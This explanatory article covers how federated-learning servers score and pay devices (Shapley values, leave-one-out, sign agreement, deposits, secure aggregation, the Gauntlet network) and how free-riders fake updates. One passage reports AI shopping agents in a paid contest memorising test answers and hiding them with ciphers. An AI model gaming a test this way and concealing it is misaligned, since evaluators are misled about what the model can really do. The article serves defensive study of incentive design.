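The simplest method uses test examples that the server keeps private. The server computes the current model's loss on them, applies one device's update and computes the loss again. The fall in loss is the device's score. With ten devices this takes eleven evaluations, one for the current model and one for each update.

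A device can score well this way even if its update only repeats what the others sent. Leave-one-out scoring instead compares the average of all the updates with the average that omits one device. The exact version retrains the model without each device in turn, so three devices need four full training runs. Nishio, Shinkuma and Mandayam (2020), in *Estimation of Individual Device Contributions for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, avoid this by rebuilding the average without each device after every round and adding up the differences. Their version needs no extra uploads, and in a test with three devices on MNIST it took 46% to 49% less computation than retraining. Both methods gave the highest score to the device that held only the digits 7 to 9, while the other two held 0 to 6.

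Leave-one-out has the opposite fault. If two devices hold the same data, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the gain from adding a device over every order in which the devices could join. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three participants, here called A, B and C. Alone, A and B are each worth 50 and C is worth 10. A and B together are worth 60, C with either of them is worth 90, and all three are worth 100.

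C adds 10 in the two orders where it comes first and 40 in the other four, so its Shapley value is (2 × 10 + 4 × 40)/6 = 30. A adds 50 when it comes first (two orders), 80 when it joins only C, 10 when it joins only B, and 10 when it comes last (two orders), so its value is 35. B's value is also 35.

| Measure | A | B | C | Total | Models to test: 3 devices | 10 devices | 30 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
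| Each update alone | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Leave-one-out, rebuilt each round | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Shapley value | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100 | 8 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |

C earns a fifth as much as A under one measure and four times as much under another. Only the Shapley values add up to what the model is worth.

Computing the exact Shapley value requires a model for every possible group of devices. Liu and colleagues build these models from the stored updates instead of retraining them, but testing them still took about 98.5% of the computing time in a trial with ten participants. Their method, GTG-Shapley, adds devices one at a time in different orders, stops each order once the remaining devices can add little, and skips whole rounds in which the model barely improved. It was 7.4 times as fast as the best rival when all participants had similar data, and its estimates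 stayed within 0.01 of the exact values in four of five tests. However, every device scores zero in a skipped round, so if payments followed these scores, devices that train late, when improvements are small, would earn nothing despite having their usual costs.

Shapley scores also depend on how the server combines the updates. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, ran more than 20,000 training runs with eight combining rules and three or five participants. When the participants' datasets differed greatly in size, their rewards disagreed by more than 10% on average, even under the best rules. When the datasets were nearly equal, paying everyone the same came closer to the correct shares than any Shapley calculation did. (They took dataset size as the correct share, which is reasonable only because nobody in their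 tests had bad data or lied.)

### Paying for agreement

A less resource-intensive approach needs no test set. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, reduce each update to its signs, meaning whether it raises or lowers each parameter. The server pairs two devices and pays 1 if their signs match at the same parameter. It then subtracts 1 if one device's sign at a randomly chosen parameter matches the other's sign at a different randomly chosen parameter, which corrects for chance agreement.

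Suppose each honest device gets the sign of the useful update right for 70% of parameters. Two honest devices match on a given parameter with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, against 0.5 by chance, so each earns 0.08 per parameter on average. A device that sends random signs earns 0 on average, and one that reverses its signs earns −0.08. The computation needed to compare signs grows in proportion to the number of devices, the number of partners for each and the number of parameters. Witt and colleagues found that the method took orders of magnitude less computation than estimating Shapley values. When they tested it on language models that clients were adapting to four subject areas, free-riders earned about nothing and clients that reversed their signs had strongly negative earnings.

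The proof requires that fewer than half the devices cheat. But a minority can still profit by sending identical fakes. Suppose three of ten devices agree on the same random signs and the server picks each device's partner at random. A cheat is paired with another cheat two times in nine, and the two then match on every sign, so a cheat earns 0.11 on average, while an honest device earns 0.05. The server would also have to look for suspiciously similar updates.

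Paying for agreement also underpays participants with unusual data. Liu and colleagues point out that a participant with knowledge the others lack may be worth more than one whose model resembles theirs. C, in the example above, would probably agree least with the others and add the most.

### How devices fake an update

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to describe devices that invent updates without any data in order to collect rewards. The simplest fake is to return the server's model unchanged. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, prove that training still converges, on average, to the model the honest devices would have produced. Suppose a one-number model starts at 0, honest devices return 3 every round, and a free-rider claims a third of all the examples. The model moves to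 2, then 2.67, then 2.89. The free-rider slows training but doesn't spoil the result, so the server may never notice a problem.

A server can easily spot an unchanged model, so Fraboni and colleagues also study free-riders that add random noise to it. They show that training still converges. Most defences look for updates that stand out, and the researchers note that such defences are poorly suited to an attacker trying not to disturb training.

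A device can also fake an update by subtracting the previous shared model from the current one and submitting the difference as new work. While training is progressing steadily, another step in the same direction often lowers the loss, so the device can earn money for the other devices' past work. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) describes free-riders that add noise to these updates, because several devices using this trick would otherwise send identical ones. They may also train honestly in early rounds and start cheating later, so a server that checks only newcomers would miss them.

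A device that copies another's update earns full pay if the server scores each update alone. Under leave-one-out scoring, neither the copy nor the original earns anything. The Shapley value splits the credit between them, which gives an owner a reason to register the same device twice. Suppose phones A and B have the same data, and a model trained by either or both is worth 60. Each phone gets 30. If A's owner registers A a second time, each of the three identical contributors gets 20, so A's owner collects 40.

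Devices can also tune their updates to the test set if they can guess its contents. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes this happening in a paid contest for AI shopping agents. Within weeks, the leading entries had stored the answers to the test questions and scored over 90% without doing any shopping. When the organisers began catching them, some entrants disguised the stored answers with simple ciphers. A server that pays for lower loss should draw fresh test examples each round and choose them only after the updates arrive.

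### Why noise pays

Suppose an idle device adds a little noise to the old model and the server's reading of its improvement is pure chance, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The server pays p per unit of measured improvement and treats negative readings as zero. Half the time the device gets nothing. The other half, the average reading is 0.8σ. Its average pay is therefore

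p × σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4pσ

per round, before its upload cost. Idling is profitable whenever 0.4pσ is more than e.

At a price of 5, device A (c = 1, e = 1) would normally supply 2.5 units and earn 5.25. With σ = 3, it could earn almost 5 by doing nothing. It earns more by training, but it supplies only 1.8 units because extra work earns nothing in rounds when the reading is negative. The server pays A 11.6 on average for those 1.8 units, or about 6.4 per unit.

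Device C is worse for the server. With σ = 3, it joins at a price of 5, which it would normally refuse, trains about a third of a unit and collects 6.9 on average. The server therefore pays about 20 per unit for training that is worth 10 per unit.

The idle device also chooses how much noise to add. More noise makes the readings vary more, but random changes usually make a trained model worse. The average reading therefore falls below zero, which limits what the device can gain.

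### Remedies and what they cost honest devices

The server can average the readings over n rounds before it applies the cutoff at zero. Averaging divides the standard deviation by √n, so an idle device takes part only if 0.4pσ/√n is at least e. With p = 5 and σ = 3, 36 rounds are enough to deter an idle device with A's upload cost. An honest device's average profit returns to nearly 5.25, but A now has to spend about 261 on training and uploads before its first payment.

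The server can also let the payment go negative. An idle device then earns exactly zero on average, however large σ is, and loses e by taking part. An honest device's participation condition is unchanged on average, but its payments vary widely. Device A would owe the server money in about 20% of rounds and make a loss in about 36%. A risk-averse owner will want a higher price, which affects the participation condition in the same way as a higher upload cost.

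A phone owner is unlikely to pay a bill for a bad reading, so the server needs a deposit to take the money from. It can also keep the deposit of any device it catches cheating in an audit. Suppose the server audits 10% of updates, always catches a fake, and would otherwise pay 12.5 for it. The cheat's average profit is

0.9 × 12.5 − 0.1 × deposit − 1

which is negative if the deposit is more than 102.5.

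The deposit and audits that keep out cheats also cost honest devices money, and can drive out those with thin margins. If an audit wrongly condemns 5% of the honest updates it examines, A loses about 0.58 a round on average and B about 0.54. If tying up the deposit costs an owner 1% a round, each loses about another 1.03. A's profit falls from 5.25 to 3.65, but B leaves because its profit was only 1.13, less than its combined losses.

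| Remedy | An idle device takes part if | An honest device takes part if |
|---|---|---|
| Negative readings count as zero (no remedy) | 0.4pσ ≥ e | Its profit, including pay for lucky readings, is at least 0 |
| Average over n rounds | 0.4pσ/√n ≥ e | px − cx² − e ≥ 0, and it can wait n rounds for its pay |
| Payment can go negative | Never | px − cx² − e ≥ the owner's charge for risk |
| Deposit and audits | Its unaudited pay outweighs the risk to its deposit | px − cx² − e ≥ wrongful penalties plus the cost of the deposit |

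Few networks have tested trainer deposits against real cheats. *MAGNET* (2026) builds deposit penalties into a decentralised training network. It also uses commit-reveal, in which participants publish a fingerprint of their work before the work itself, so that nobody can copy it in time. These features have passed software tests, but the network has not yet been tested in public with adversarial participants.

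Audits are harder in federated learning than in most settings because the server doesn't have the data it would need to repeat part of a device's training and compare the results. Recomputation also penalizes a device that improves on the prescribed method, for example by training on more data than the server required. Hardware that proves which program a device ran would help, though Witt and colleagues warn that it may not be feasible on phones.

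### When the server can't see individual updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the devices' updates but no single update. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates of A, B and C are 4, 7 and 1, and the secret numbers are 20 for A and B, 35 for A and C, and 50 for B and C. A sends 4 + 20 + 35 = 59, B sends 7 − 20 + 50 = 37, and C sends 1 − 35 − 50 = −84. The messages add up to 12, the same as the true updates, but the server can't work out a device's update from its message.

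All four measures need each participant's separate update. GTG-Shapley stores every participant's update in every round, and the agreement method needs the sign of every parameter. A server that uses secure aggregation can therefore measure only how much the whole group improved the model.

The server could pay the group and split the money equally, but this weakens the incentive to train. If ten phones like A share a price of 5 per unit, a phone earns only 0.5 for each extra unit it trains, so it supplies 0.25 units instead of 2.5. Paying every phone the full 5 for each unit the group produces would restore the incentive, but the server would then pay 50 for a unit worth 10, unless it also charged the phones a fee to join.

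The server could also form new random groups each round and infer from the groups' results which devices tend to improve the model. This takes many rounds when the readings are noisy, and the more precisely the server measures a device's contribution, the more it learns about that device. A third option is to measure contributions inside secure hardware. The secure servers that now train Gboard's models could in principle run a program that scores each phone and releases only the payment, though the payment would still reveal something about the owner's data.

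### Networks that pay for measured improvement

The best evidence on paying for measured improvement comes from open networks that train language models over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a payment scheme that runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Anyone could join the training run without approval, and it trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds.

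In Gauntlet, a computer called a validator scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on randomly chosen text. The validator applies only part of the update, because a full step based on one participant's work often raises the loss. Scores still varied greatly between rounds, even when a participant kept the same strategy. Participants' relative positions were much steadier, so Gauntlet ranks five randomly chosen participants in each round. It combines these rankings into a rating over time, as in chess, which is another way of averaging over rounds.

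To catch copying and double registration, the validator assigns each participant its own portion of the text. An update trained on that portion should lower the loss more there than on other text. A copied update lowers the loss about equally on both, so the participant's score drifts towards zero. Missing the deadline or falling out of sync with the shared model cuts this part of the score by a quarter each time, so five failures in a row leave 24% of it.

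Gauntlet divides a reward in proportion to the square of the gap between each participant's score and the lowest score. Squaring makes it unprofitable for a strong participant to split into several weak ones, but it also favors large participants. If scores rose in proportion to spending, three equal participants would each spend 44% of the reward in equilibrium and receive 33%, so at least one would leave. The live run combined updates from the 15 best participants in each round, so scores probably rose more slowly than spending.

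The paid-for model did about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of rounds. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the paid-for model scored 59.2% on a set of easy science questions, against 58.9% for the conventional one. The paid-for model learned faster in the first half of training, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that the payments encouraged participants to process more data than the default. They couldn't measure how much data participants processed, but they estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model, so the network may have used more data to reach the same result.

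*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used the same scheme to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In total, at least 70 participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active in a round and the validator accepted 16.9 of their updates, so about 30% of the submitted work went unused. Some of that surplus was deliberate, because spare participants can replace any that drop out.

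The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag, scoring 84.3% against 80.6%. So paid strangers can train a large model to about the standard of a 2023 data-center model. But neither run compared Gauntlet with a simpler payment rule, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to measuring each contribution.

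The payments also depended on more than the scores. Validators post deposits that they risk losing if they score dishonestly, but the participants who train don't post any. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examined ways to tie rewards across the network more closely to performance, and the change with the largest effect almost eliminated the link between rewards and the amount people had staked, which the network relies on for its security. According to The TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, a community news article, the training project destroyed half of the tokens meant for participants during the 72-billion-parameter run. After the run, it destroyed 95% and gave the rest to the top-ranked participant, or destroyed 100% if it detected cheating. In April 2026 the same site reported that the Covenant team had left Bittensor.

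Gauntlet's main defence against fake updates would not carry over to phones. Gauntlet trains on public text, so the validator can assign each participant a portion of the text and test their update on it. A phone's data are private, so the server can score the phone's update only on the server's own test data. An owner whose data differ from that test set could train honestly and still earn very little.
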